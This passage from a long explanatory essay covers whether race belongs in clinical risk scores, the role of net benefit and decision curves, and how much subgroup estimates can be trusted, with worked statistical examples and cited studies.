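P(disease | X) = Σ P(disease | X, race r) × P(race r | X),

where X stands for all the other inputs and the sum runs over the racial groups. Suppose the heart score gives a risk of 10% to a Black patient and 6% to a White patient with the same other inputs, and 20% of people with those inputs are Black. The race-unaware risk is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 6% = 6.8% for both. A doctor with a 7.5% threshold would treat neither, though the Black patient should have a statin if the race-aware figure is right.

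Coots and colleagues assumed that the race-aware predictions were right. By that standard, the race-unaware predictions underestimated the risk of heart disease and lung cancer for Black people. They overestimated the risk of breast and lung cancer for Asian people and of lung cancer for Hispanic people. For White people, who are the majority, the race-unaware predictions were close to correct for all three diseases.

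### Gains in utility

The study reports utility on a slightly different scale from net benefit. A person who gets no intervention scores 0. Intervening costs c and brings a benefit of 1 if the person has the disease, so the score is 1 − c with the disease and −c without it. For a person whose risk is exactly t, the expected score is t(1 − c) − (1 − t)c = t − c. This has to be 0 at the threshold, so c equals t. The utility per person is therefore

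TP × (1 − t) − FP × t = (1 − t) × NB.

Their figures are 7.5% lower than net benefit for heart disease and about 2% lower for the two cancers. On their scale, treating someone with a risk of r is worth exactly r − t, so the figures below use that scale unless marked as net benefit.

| Disease | Utility of the race-unaware model, per 10,000 | Gain from adding race, per 10,000 | Share of people with the same decision | Average distance from the threshold among the rest |
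|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 388 | 2.0 | 98% | 1.0 points |
| Breast cancer | 11 | 0.49 | 97% | 0.16 points |
| Lung cancer | 158 | 1.76 | 95% | 0.35 points |

The second column compares the race-unaware model with treating nobody. The last column follows from the two before it. For heart disease, about 200 of 10,000 people get a different decision, and together they gain 2.0, or 0.01 each on average. A person gains 0.01 when their risk is one percentage point from the threshold.

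No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases. Black people gained most for heart disease, Asian people for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer. For each disease, this was the group whose risk the race-unaware model misestimated most.

The loss formula from the section on calibration shows why such visible errors reduce benefit so little. On this scale the loss is f(t) × δ²/2, because about f(t) × δ people get the wrong decision and each loses δ/2 on average. Coots and colleagues give the same two reasons, that few people are near the threshold and that those who are have little at stake. Cancer thresholds are also so low that a large relative error is small in absolute terms. For example, a model that gives 2% to someone whose risk is 2.5% underestimates the risk by a fifth, which is only half a percentage point.

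### Diabetes screening in dollars

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern earlier in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*. They predicted diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race, in about 18,000 people from the same survey, and could compare the predictions with how many people had diabetes. With the model without race, about 2% of Asian people with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes, compared with just under 1.5% of White people with a predicted risk of 2%.

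They set the cost of screening at 1 unit and the benefit of finding a case at 70, which makes the threshold 1/70, or about 1.4%. They valued one unit at $100, so a detected case is worth $7,000. Dividing the gains by $7,000 puts them on the same scale as the gains for the other three diseases.

| Group | Share with the same decision | Gain from adding race, per person | Gain per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
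| Asian | 84% | $7.77 | 11 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 | 2.3 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 | 0.07 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 | 0.06 |
| Everyone | | $1.50 | 2.1 |

The race-aware model benefits White people by sparing some of them an unnecessary test. The race-unaware model underestimates risk for Black and Hispanic people, but they gain almost nothing from the race-aware model because few of them are close enough to the threshold for the decision to change.

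*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses the same survey but counts wrong decisions, and its results are much less reassuring. It estimates that, without race in the model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have one whose expected benefit did not justify it. For example, the race-unaware model gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, but the true figure is close to 2%.

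With the values above, missing the test costs this patient 2% × $7,000 − $100 = $40 on average. About 49 in 50 such patients save $100, and the other loses $6,900. A risk-averse patient may consider missing the test worse than losing $40, but could then also choose a lower threshold.

### When there is too little treatment

The gains from adding race are small only because the cut-off is at the point where treating and not treating are equally good. Coots and colleagues also consider a shortage in which only people with a heart risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, can have a statin, although treatment is still worthwhile from 7.5%. In that case, adding race is worth about 80 per 10,000 to Black patients, on top of about 533 from the race-unaware model.

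Suppose a model underestimates a group's risk by δ, and K is the cut-off. People with a true risk between K and K + δ miss out. Each would have gained r − t, which averages K − t + δ/2, so the group loses about

f(K) × δ × (K − t + δ/2).

If K equals t, the loss follows the usual δ² formula. If K is far above t, the δ/2 term hardly matters and the loss grows almost in proportion to δ. With a density of 5, an error of 2 percentage points produces a loss of 10 per 10,000 at a cut-off of 7.5% and 55 per 10,000 at a cut-off of 12%. Halving the error reduces the first loss to 2.5 but the second only to 25.

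These numbers are reasonably close to the published ones. With an error of 2.7 points and the same density, the loss is 79 at a cut-off of 12%, compared with a reported gain of about 80 for Black patients, and 18 at a cut-off of 7.5%, compared with a reported maximum of 17 without a shortage. The diabetes study reports a similar jump. The gain for racial minorities would be roughly ten times as large if doctors could screen only the riskiest half of Americans, which would mean a cut-off of about 6%.

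The formula leaves out the people who lose a place. Suppose the number of places is fixed and the population of 10,000 has two groups, both with a density of 5. The race-unaware model underestimates risk by 2 percentage points in group 1, which has 1,000 members, and overestimates it by 0.22 percentage points in group 2, which has 9,000. Correcting both errors moves 100 places from group 2 to group 1. The table shows each group's total gain, in units of the benefit of treating one person who has the disease.

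| Group | Treatment for everyone above 7.5% | Fixed places, cut-off 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +1.0 | +5.5 |
| Group 2 | +0.1 | **−4.4** |
| Everyone | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Without a shortage, both groups gain, because the 100 people in group 2 who no longer get treatment had a risk below 7.5%. With a shortage, group 2 loses four fifths as much as group 1 gains, because the 100 people who lose treatment have a risk just under 12% and would have benefited almost as much as the people who replace them.

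The total gain is the same in both columns. When the number of people treated is fixed, t cancels out, and the total changes only by the difference in risk between the people who gain a place and the people who lose one. A shortage therefore makes accuracy far more valuable to the underestimated group, but does not by itself make it more valuable to the population.

Coots and colleagues' results for different cut-offs are in the direction this predicts. They write that race-aware scores for heart disease and lung cancer would give Black patients higher priority and lower-risk Hispanic, Asian and White patients lower priority. But they use the same cut-off for both models instead of fixing the number of places. If more people score above 12% with the race-aware model, part of the gain comes from treating more people, which would be impossible with a fixed number of places. Their figures are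 therefore better evidence of which groups benefit from the change than of the effect of allocating a fixed supply.

When care is limited, giving it to a higher-risk patient instead of a lower-risk one is easy to defend. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states used race-aware rules to allocate scarce drugs on the principle of "equal treatment for equal risk". Leaving race out of such rules gives some higher-risk patients lower priority than lower-risk ones, so Coots and colleagues advise considering race more carefully in models for rationing than in models that help one patient decide.

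### Manski's argument and its critics

In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2022), the economist Charles Manski gives a general argument that race-free risk assessment "would harm patients of all races". Manski assumes that a doctor wants the best result for each patient and knows the true risk for people with any given set of characteristics. The doctor should then choose the best treatment for each set. Dividing patients into finer groups can't make the average result worse, and it improves the result whenever the best treatment differs between the new groups. Leaving out race merges groups that the doctor could have treated separately.

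Under these assumptions, no racial group can be better off with a race-unaware model. But a group loses only if some of its decisions change, so it is too strong to say that "all races" lose. In the example with risks of 10% and 6%, the Black patient loses a worthwhile statin and the White patient loses nothing. In the diabetes data, Black and Hispanic people lost almost nothing. The result also requires, as Manski states, that one patient's care does not affect another's. That condition fails when places are limited, and group 2 in the table would then be better off if doctors kept using the race-unaware model.

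Manski responds to the objection that race is a social category and not a biological one by arguing that prediction doesn't depend on this. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer without knowing how much of its effect comes from shared genes and how much from shared surroundings. Some people want a plausible causal mechanism before using race, and he replies that a risk estimate needs only a statistical association. He accepts that genetic data and better information about patients' surroundings could one day make race unnecessary.

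Critics doubt that race adjustments have helped patients. In a 2020 article quoted by Manski, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones object that many race-adjusted algorithms "may direct more attention or resources to white patients". *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a common example, a formula that raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients by about 16% on the theory that they have more muscle. This made their kidneys look healthier, which delayed diagnosis and access to transplants. Others worry that using race encourages doctors to believe in innate differences between races.

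Manski's theorem assumes accurate estimates, so it does not answer the kidney example if the adjusted estimate was wrong. The kidney example, in turn, does not count against using race where it makes predictions fit outcomes better. In the diabetes data, leaving race out withholds screening from Asian patients. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether patients of different races with the same estimate have the same outcomes, which researchers can settle for each formula.

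Lung function is a harder case because the outcome itself is in dispute. Doctors compare the amount of air a patient can blow out in one second with a reference value for healthy people. Reference values that differ by race treat the lower average among Black people as normal. If pollution or dangerous work causes part of the difference, doctors using those values will miss disease. A 2022 equation uses one reference for everyone. Adibi and Sadatsafavi fitted it to data on 9,878 adults and found that it behaves as if harmful exposures caused 62% of the gap between Black and White people. That share comes from how the developers averaged the groups, not from a measurement, so removing race changed the assumption about causes but did not eliminate it.

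The best reference value also depends on the decision. A low reading can help a patient get treatment or disability payments, but it can also cause a firefighter to lose a job. In 1978, American rules on cotton dust required a race adjustment to protect Black job applicants from discrimination. An analyst would need different utilities for each use and could reach opposite conclusions about the same formula.

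### Race and the quality of records

Race can also improve predictions because other information is less reliable for some patients. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black. Among Black participants, 5.9% reported a family history of the disease and 7.2% did not know, compared with 8.4% and 4.4% of White participants. But a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%), so their family histories were probably less complete.

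"No family history" should reassure a doctor less if the record misses many affected relatives. In the model with race, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 80% for White participants and by 2% for Black participants. In the model without race, it raised the odds by 26% for everyone. That model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race improved calibration in both groups but barely changed the AUC, which rose from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 for White participants. Family history remained more predictive for White participants when the researchers added education, income and insurance.

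The makeup of the high-risk group changed much more than the AUC. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. For every 10,000 participants, about 415 places in that half went to Black people instead of White people.

Zink and colleagues compared predictions and shares rather than utility, but the difference in utility can be roughly estimated. The average ten-year risk is only 1.4%. If the people who moved into the high-risk half had a true risk 0.3 percentage points higher than the people they replaced, that half would include about one more future cancer per 10,000 participants. As in the example with fixed places, the two groups' shares change a lot while the total hardly changes.

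The best remedy is to record family history properly, which Zink and colleagues say medicine should aim for. Until then, race is a crude indicator of how reliable a patient's recorded family history is. They also warn that including race can make predictions worse if the model overfits or if the records of who got the disease are biased.

### A case where race did not help

Manski's result applies to true risks, but a real model has to estimate them. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) used data on 4,230 patients of a Californian health system to build four models that predict whether colorectal cancer will return within three years of surgery. One model left out race. The "race-sensitive" model included it and let its effect vary with the stage of the cancer. A third let race change the effect of every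 predictor, and the fourth was fitted separately to each group.

The table gives their standardized net benefit, in percent, at a 5% threshold, where "treating" means close follow-up. Bold marks the best figure in each column.

| Policy | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without race | **62.7** | **72.5** | 65.2 | 65.7 | **65.4** |
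| Race-sensitive | 60.4 | 70.9 | 66.2 | **67.5** | 64.6 |
| Race changes every effect | 60.4 | 72.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 63.9 |
| Separate models | 61.1 | 71.4 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 63.9 |
| Follow everyone closely | 50.5 | 70.5 | **67.5** | 62.3 | 59.8 |

The model without race does best overall and for White and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely beats all four models.

Multiplying these figures by each group's recurrence rate, which ranged from 9.5% to 13.8%, converts them to ordinary net benefit. Compared with the model without race, the race-sensitive model has a net benefit about 22 per 10,000 lower among both White and Black patients, about 13 higher among Hispanic patients, and about 22 higher among Asian patients. The study had only 554 Black and 490 Asian patients, so the difference in each of these groups is about one recurrence. Khor and colleagues give no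 confidence intervals for net benefit, and chance could easily account for differences this small.

Among White patients, the difference is about five recurrences. The race-sensitive model lowered their predicted risks and moved roughly 110 of them below the 5% threshold. About 10 of the 110 (9%) had a recurrence, so on average the group would have been better off with close follow-up.

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the models fairer because it improved several measures of accuracy in minority groups. Calibration improved most clearly among Black patients, whose calibration slope moved from 1.51 to 1.09. A slope above 1 indicates underfitting, which never did harm in Van Calster and Vickers's simulations, and correcting it brought no visible benefit at a 5% threshold. The models with more freedom to fit each group did worse overall, which Khor and colleagues attribute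 to the small numbers of patients in some groups.

### Testing the argument that the gains are small

Coots and colleagues' result depends on the race-aware scores being accurate, which is doubtful for heart disease. The 2013 equations come in only two racial versions, Black and non-Hispanic White, and doctors use the White version for everyone else, so the study can't show what Asian or Hispanic people would gain from a score that fitted them. The equations also overestimate risk. If they exaggerate the difference between Black and White patients too, part of the apparent gain from using race would really be unnecessary prescriptions. The diabetes study is less vulnerable to this problem because it compared predictions with measured diabetes.

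A race-unaware model built from scratch could do better than one with race averaged out, since it could include factors related to race, such as deprivation. The gain from adding race would then be even smaller. In the diabetes study, however, the errors by race persisted when the researchers added sex, waist size, family history, income, insurance and access to food.

The study also assumes that treatment is equally valuable to everyone who needs it. Coots and colleagues checked this for age. The people correctly selected by each model had nearly the same ages, so giving more weight to younger patients would change little. Differences between races could matter more. Black women in the United States get breast cancer less often than White women, but their death rate from it is 40% higher. If preventing a case were worth 40% more to a Black woman and the burden of the drug were the same,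 her treatment threshold would fall from 1.67% to about 1.2%. A race-aware model with a single threshold would not account for this either, so the doctor would need a race-specific threshold. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could make using race more valuable than they estimated.

Small gains per person can add up. For 100 million people, a gain of 2.0 per 10,000 is equivalent to 20,000 more correct treatments. If statins prevent 27.5% of heart attacks and strokes, the figure Pfohl and colleagues used, the gain would prevent about 5,500 of these events over ten years. That is still only 0.5% of the benefit the race-unaware model already achieves.

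How much that matters depends on what harm using race would do. The diabetes study suggests that a loss of trust in medicine could outweigh the clinical gains. Based on the table of gains, the average gain from using race in the heart score would disappear if it led more than about 1 in 200 patients to ignore the score and go without treatment. The threshold is about 1 in 90 for lung cancer and about 1 in 23 for breast cancer. For Black patients in the shortage example it is about 1 in 8, so it would take a much larger loss of trust to outweigh the gain. Manski knew of no research on how many Americans object to race in risk scores or how strongly, so nobody can yet say whether the real proportion is above or below these thresholds.

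### The American heart score without race

The 2026 American cholesterol guideline replaced the 2013 equations with PREVENT, which does not use race. Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues (2026) write in the *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* that race and ethnicity were left out because they did not add predictive value. PREVENT's developers used data on about 3.3 million American adults and tested the equations on another 3.3 million, whereas the older equations came from about 25,000 people. The guideline reports that PREVENT is better calibrated than the older equations in all demographic subgroups. Doctors can also enter a patient's postcode as a measure of social deprivation.

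Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, give a different reason for removing race. They cite a scientific consensus that racial differences in heart risk reflect social rather than biological causes. Manski points out that this would not justify leaving race out if including it improved the predictions. The claim to test is therefore that race adds nothing to the predictions.

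The Californian data from Au and colleagues suggest that race or ethnicity would still improve predictions somewhat in that health system, where PREVENT's base equation overestimated risk for Asian members and underestimated it for White members. If the same errors applied to the statin score, doctors using a 5% threshold would start treating Asian patients at a true risk of 4.2% and White patients at 6.0%. With a density of 5, the loss formula gives a loss in net benefit of about 1 per 10,000 Asian patients and 2 per 10,000 White patients. A single "Asian" category would correct only part of the error, because the size of the error varied widely among Asian subgroups.

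Uncertainty about the threshold is larger than these errors. The guideline's 3% limit is the risk at which a moderate-dose statin prevents as many heart attacks and strokes as it causes cases of diabetes. If the drug prevents 35% of events, treating 95 people at that risk for ten years prevents about one event and causes about one case of diabetes. Blumenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the two outcomes are not equally severe. If a case of diabetes were half as bad as a heart attack or stroke, the threshold would be 1.5%.

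Changes in predicted risk are also a poor guide to changes in treatment. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* reports that, in one primary care population, PREVENT lowered the average predicted ten-year risk from 7.5% to 3.6%. Predicted risk fell most for older, male and Black patients. But at the old 7.5% threshold, statin recommendations fell by the largest proportion among younger, female and Black patients, probably because more of them had been just above it.

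The full guideline changes much more than the score. Spitz and colleagues estimate that it raises the share of adults eligible for a statin from 39.8% to 54.3%, mostly by adding new criteria and lowering the age limit. Black adults make up 10.3% of the study population, 8.9% of those who become eligible and 16.3% of those who lose eligibility. The 16.3% figure comes from a sample of only 80 people and has a confidence interval of 8% to 29%.

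The event rate among people who lose a treatment recommendation is more informative than how many people lose one. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* applied the new score and thresholds to 6,098 adults in a long-running multi-ethnic study. Among those no longer recommended a statin, 4.9% had a heart attack, stroke or similar event over about ten years. Their average loss of net benefit was almost zero at a threshold of 5% and about 0.02 true positives per person at a threshold of 3%. Calculating the event rate separately for Black, White, Hispanic and Asian participants would show which groups, if any, the change left worse off.

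## How far an estimate for one group can be trusted

Splitting a study into groups leaves fewer people in each, so chance has more influence on the results. The data can also be wrong in ways that differ between groups, and a larger study doesn't correct that.

### The standard error of a difference

In group B of the earlier example, the new model's net benefit at a threshold of 10% was 211 per 10,000 lower than that of treating everyone. To see how far this difference could be off by chance, we can score each of the 2,000 people on the difference between the two policies. The 380 people the model selects are treated under both policies, so they score 0. The 200 people with the outcome whom the model leaves out each score −1, for a lost true positive. The 1,420 people without the outcome whom it leaves out each score w = t/(1 − t), for an avoided false positive, where t is the threshold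 and w is therefore 1/9.

The average score is the difference in net benefit, Δ = w × TN − FN, where FN and TN are shares of the group. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √n, which gives

SE = √[(FN + w² × TN − Δ²)/n].

With FN = 0.1 and TN = 0.71, the standard error is 0.0074, or 74 per 10,000. The table shows how this changes if the same shares come from smaller studies. The last column is the chance that a significance test at the 5% level would detect a true loss of 211 per 10,000.

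| People from group B | Standard error per 10,000 | 95% interval for the difference | Chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 74 | −355 to −67 | 82% |
| 500 | 147 | −500 to +77 | 30% |
| 200 | 233 | −667 to +245 | 15% |

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the missed cases, because w² is only 1/81. At low thresholds, the standard error is roughly the square root of the number of people with the outcome whom the two policies treat differently, divided by n. In the colorectal cancer study by Khor and colleagues, there were about 10 such people among White patients. The loss of about five true positives in this group therefore has a standard error of about √10, or 3, and could easily be due to chance.

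The standard error of the difference in net benefit between two models depends on how often they classify the same person differently, so it can't be calculated from each model's totals of true and false positives alone. In group B, the new model's net benefit is 300 per 10,000 lower than the old one's. The standard error of that difference is 51 per 10,000 if the new model selects only people the old one also selected, and 88 if the two selections overlap as little as possible.

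Calculating a separate interval for each policy and checking whether they overlap is also a mistake. A sample that happens to contain few cases lowers the net benefit of both policies, and much of that error cancels out in the difference between them. In the example, treating the two estimates as independent would give the difference a standard error of about 120 instead of 74.

The formula assumes that the model was fixed before anyone collected the data. If the model was fitted to data from the same people, the estimate is too favourable as well as uncertain. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, found that the best correction for this was repeated tenfold cross-validation, which tests the model on people left out of the fitting. They also describe confidence intervals and a version of net benefit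 for studies that lose track of some patients.

### A pooled curve or separate curves

Many researchers draw one decision curve for the whole population. If a reader uses that curve to look up a group's net benefit at the group's own threshold, the result can be wrong. Kerr and colleagues show this with two models and two groups, whose thresholds are 40% and 60%. The table gives net benefit per 10,000.

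| | Group S1, threshold 40% | Group S2, threshold 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Model I, pooled curve | 2,020 | 1,400 |
| Model I, group's own curve | 2,020 | 1,400 |
| Model II, pooled curve | 1,960 | 1,340 |
| Model II, group's own curve | **1,430** | **1,910** |

Model I is slightly better for both groups on the pooled curves, but on the groups' own curves it is much better for S1 and much worse for S2. The pooled curve is correct for a group only if the group matches the population in prevalence and in the distribution of predicted risks among people with and without the outcome. Kerr and colleagues consider this unlikely when the groups' thresholds differ, and recommend a separate analysis for each group.

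Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg discussed subgroups in a 2017 letter, *Decision curves, calibration, and subgroups*. According to Wang and colleagues, the three think the evidence should be compelling before anyone draws different conclusions for different groups.

The pooled estimate is precise but may describe the group badly, while the group's own estimate may be far off by chance. On average, the pooled estimate is the better guide if it differs from the group's true value by less than the standard error of the group's own estimate (ignoring the pooled estimate's own sampling error).

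In the example, the new model's net benefit is 456 per 10,000 higher than that of treating everyone in the whole population, but 211 per 10,000 lower in group B. The gap between these two differences, 667, is almost three times the standard error in a study with only 200 people from group B, so even in a study that small, the separate estimate for group B is better than the pooled one. If the true gap were 100, the pooled estimate would be better.

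The true gap is unknown, but the group's prevalence gives some indication of it and is easier to estimate than net benefit. In the example, 10.4% of the population have the outcome, compared with 20% of group B. Combining the pooled sensitivity and false positive rate with group B's prevalence shrinks the new model's lead over treating everyone from 456 to 36. The rest of the gap arises because the model detects only half the cases in group B but three quarters in group A.

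### Deciding without statistical significance

Vickers, Van Calster, Wynants and Steyerberg argue against significance tests for net benefit in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (2023). They reason that a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient without waiting for another study, so the best choice is the policy with the highest expected utility, however small its lead. They compare this to choosing between two buses to a station. If one has arrived on time for 70% of trains and the other for 67%, a passenger should take the first, even if the difference is not statistically significant.

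Testing a difference in net benefit reliably can require a very large sample. In a hypothetical study of 600 men, at a threshold of 10%, using a model to decide who gets a prostate biopsy has a net benefit 100 per 10,000 higher than biopsying everyone. This is equivalent to avoiding nine biopsies per 100 men, but the p-value is 0.058. A reliable test would need four or five times as many men at this threshold, about 12,000 at 7.5%, and more than 250,000 at 5%. Comparing two good models at a 5% threshold would take many millions of men.

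Kerr, Marsh and Janes argued in 2019 that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty, especially when current practice is to treat nobody. Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, let readers decide whether uncertainty should affect which policy they adopt. A risk-neutral reader adopts the policy with the highest estimated net benefit and uses the uncertainty only to decide whether to do more research. A risk-averse reader waits for stronger evidence, because a health service may be unable to recover the costs of a premature change.

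Waiting for more evidence makes sense when a change is hard to reverse, but requiring a significant result before making any change favours whatever is already in place. Suppose a hospital uses the new model for everyone and checks it in 200 people from group B. The loss is not significant, which in a small group mostly reflects the group's size, so the hospital keeps the model even though the best estimate is that it does harm. If the hospital had already been treating everyone in group B, the same data would have given it no reason to switch to the model.

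The probability that a policy is the best available is more useful, and the 2023 paper recommends it as an alternative. Based on the study alone, the probability that the new model is better than treating everyone in group B is 18% with 200 people and 0.2% with 2,000.

Cruz and Korthauer calculate such probabilities by simulating many plausible values of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Simulation helps in small groups, where the usual method of resampling the data can fail. In 500 heart attack patients, 36 of whom had the outcome, the resampled intervals shrank to zero width at thresholds near the highest predicted risk. A group with nobody above the threshold would likewise seem to have a net benefit of exactly 0, with no uncertainty.

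### What more data would be worth

Uncertainty matters only if it could lead to the wrong decision. The *expected value of perfect information* measures the net benefit lost because of this:

EVPI = E[highest net benefit] − highest E[net benefit].

The first term is the average result if we always knew which policy was truly best before choosing. The second is the result of choosing the policy with the best current estimate. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to testing a model on new data.

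With 2,000 people from group B, treating everyone is almost certainly better than the new model, and perfect information would be worth only 0.04 true positives per 10,000 people. With 200 people, it would be worth 23. A real study provides less than perfect information, and *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) deals with the value of a study of a given size. In the example, testing another 200 people would be worth about 8 per 10,000 and another 1,000 about 18. (These figures assume normally distributed errors and no other evidence.)

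Whether a study is worth its cost depends on how many people will face the decision. Perfect information is worth 230 true positives if 100,000 people in group B will face the decision, but only about 2 if 1,000 will. A funder who ranks studies this way will tend to leave small groups with the least certain estimates. Anyone who gives extra weight to worse-off groups can apply the same weight when ranking studies.

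### Data that are wrong for one group

The table shows how errors in the data would change the results in group B. All figures are net benefits per 10,000 at a threshold of 10%.

| Data for group B | New model | Treat all | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 1,111 | −211 |
| Records miss a quarter of the cases | 622 | 556 | **+67** |
| Half the people with the outcome are not in the data | 444 | 123 | **+321** |
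| Half the people without the outcome are not in the data | 1,583 | 2,593 | −1,009 |
| People the model selects already take a drug that prevents a quarter of cases | 622 | 833 | −211 |

In the second row, the analyst counts each treated person with an unrecorded case as a false positive instead of a true positive. This lowers net benefit by 1 + w, which equals 1/(1 − t). If records miss a share m of cases at random, then

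recorded NB = NB − m × TP/(1 − t).

Missed diagnoses lower the estimated net benefit most for the policy that treats the most cases, so they make withholding treatment look better. In the example, the wrong policy has the higher estimate once records miss more than 19% of cases. More data with the same share of missed cases would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong policy.

The best-known example of a misleading outcome is from Obermeyer and colleagues' 2019 study of an algorithm that chose patients for an extra-care programme. The algorithm predicted patients' health costs as a stand-in for need, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Patients in comparable health therefore got different scores, and far fewer Black patients qualified, as Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) note in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*.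 An analyst who used high cost as the outcome would count a very sick patient with low bills as a true negative and find nothing wrong.

The third and fourth rows are examples of selection. A hospital's records might leave out people who died before reaching the hospital, or healthy people who rarely see a doctor. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that if inclusion depends only on the model's inputs or only on group membership, the best model for each group is still correct in the full population. If inclusion depends on the outcome, the predicted risks are no longer calibrated in the full population.

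When inclusion depends on nothing but the outcome, sensitivity and specificity are still right. An analyst who knows the group's true prevalence from another source can then correct the result with

NB = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w.

This gives 900 for the new model in both rows. The correction fails if inclusion also depends on the inputs, for example if the missing cases are mostly the mildest ones.

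In the last row, the drug has already prevented 50 of the 200 cases that the model correctly predicted. As a result, the model seems less valuable than it is, and it seems to overestimate risk by a third among the people it selects. Recalibrating it on these data would lower their predicted risks, and some of them would lose the drug that is protecting them. If doctors treat one group more than another, the model will seem to overestimate risk more in the group they treat more.

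In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) deal with this by estimating what would have happened without treatment. They combine a model of outcomes in untreated people with a model of who gets treated, and the estimate is accurate in large samples if either model is correct. The method assumes that the data include everything that influences both treatment and outcome, which is often doubtful for hospital records.

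### Separating the model from the mix of patients

Even with perfect data, a group's results depend on its mix of patients. Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population to match the group on some characteristic, such as the model's inputs or its predicted risks, and then comparing the group's result with the reweighted population's. If the gap disappears, the difference in mix explains it. In the earlier example, net benefit was 111 per 10,000 in group X and 556 in group Y. Reweighting Y to have X's mix of true risks would lower its net benefit to 111.

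A very poor model can pass this check. If a model has no access to group membership, and the inputs predict the outcome in the same way in every group, its results will match across groups after reweighting on the inputs, however badly it fits. The method therefore explains gaps between groups but doesn't show whether the model performs well in any of them.

They also ran simulations in which the model's inputs included each person's group. Net benefit and log loss improved whenever group membership added information beyond the other inputs, unless those inputs already identified the group. Sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions, so an analyst who looked at only one could have concluded that a group was worse off.

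### An opioid model in two health systems

Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, tested a model that predicts which patients will still be getting opioids three to six months after surgery. Its developers had trained it on Stanford patients, 14.7% of whom had this outcome. Among 397,150 patients in the US Veterans Health Administration, 34.3% did.

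The AUC fell from 0.74 at Stanford to 0.70 among veterans, and it averaged 0.69 across subgroups and varied little between them. The model beat both default policies at thresholds of 10–50% at Stanford and 20–60% among veterans. Retraining on veterans' data raised the AUC to 0.82 and widened the threshold range to 10–80%.

The model was least useful for veterans who had taken opioids in the year before surgery. Its AUC for them was 0.63, and it underestimated risks below 60%. Naderalvojoud and colleagues write that these patients needed a threshold of about 50% to benefit from the model, compared with about 20% for patients in general. But 50% is the threshold at which treating everyone has zero net benefit, which means that about half of these veterans had the outcome. It doesn't determine what their threshold should be. At thresholds well below 50%, the best policy may be to treat all of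 them.

With almost 400,000 people, sampling error is tiny, and even an AUC gap of 0.68 against 0.70 is highly significant. The remaining doubts are about the data. The outcome is a new prescription, which is not the same as harm or even use. The researchers also left out patients who died within a year or had another operation within two to seven months. A surgeon can't know on the day of the operation who these patients will be, and they are probably more common among the sickest, so the results for patients with severe illness are less reliable than their number suggests.

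### Choosing the groups

Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI. Of these, 90% used demographic groups, mostly sex, race or ethnicity, while 19% used socioeconomic groups and 14% used clinical ones, such as patients with other illnesses. They also asked patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford whom three AI tools might harm. Their answers yielded 11 groups, mostly socioeconomic or clinical.

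Everyone belongs to many groups at once, and a model can fail in a combination of groups without failing in any one of them. But combinations soon become too small to study. Two sexes, five age bands, five ethnic groups and five levels of deprivation make 250 combinations. A study of 10,000 people spread evenly across these would have 40 in each, with perhaps four cases. Results for overlapping groups also can't be averaged to get the population's net benefit, since some people would be counted more than once.

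Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a model is exactly as good as treating everyone in each of 20 separate groups, there is a 40% chance that it will look significantly worse in at least one. With a standard error of 233 per 10,000 in each group, the worst-looking group would on average show a loss of about 430 per 10,000, although the true loss is zero. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 groups, it would widen the interval for group B in the study of 2,000 to between −433 and +11.

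Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a few hypotheses stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for problems to test later. Neher and Wolfson's method, published in August 2026, is a systematic way to explore. Their "unfairness tree" searches for groups in three steps:

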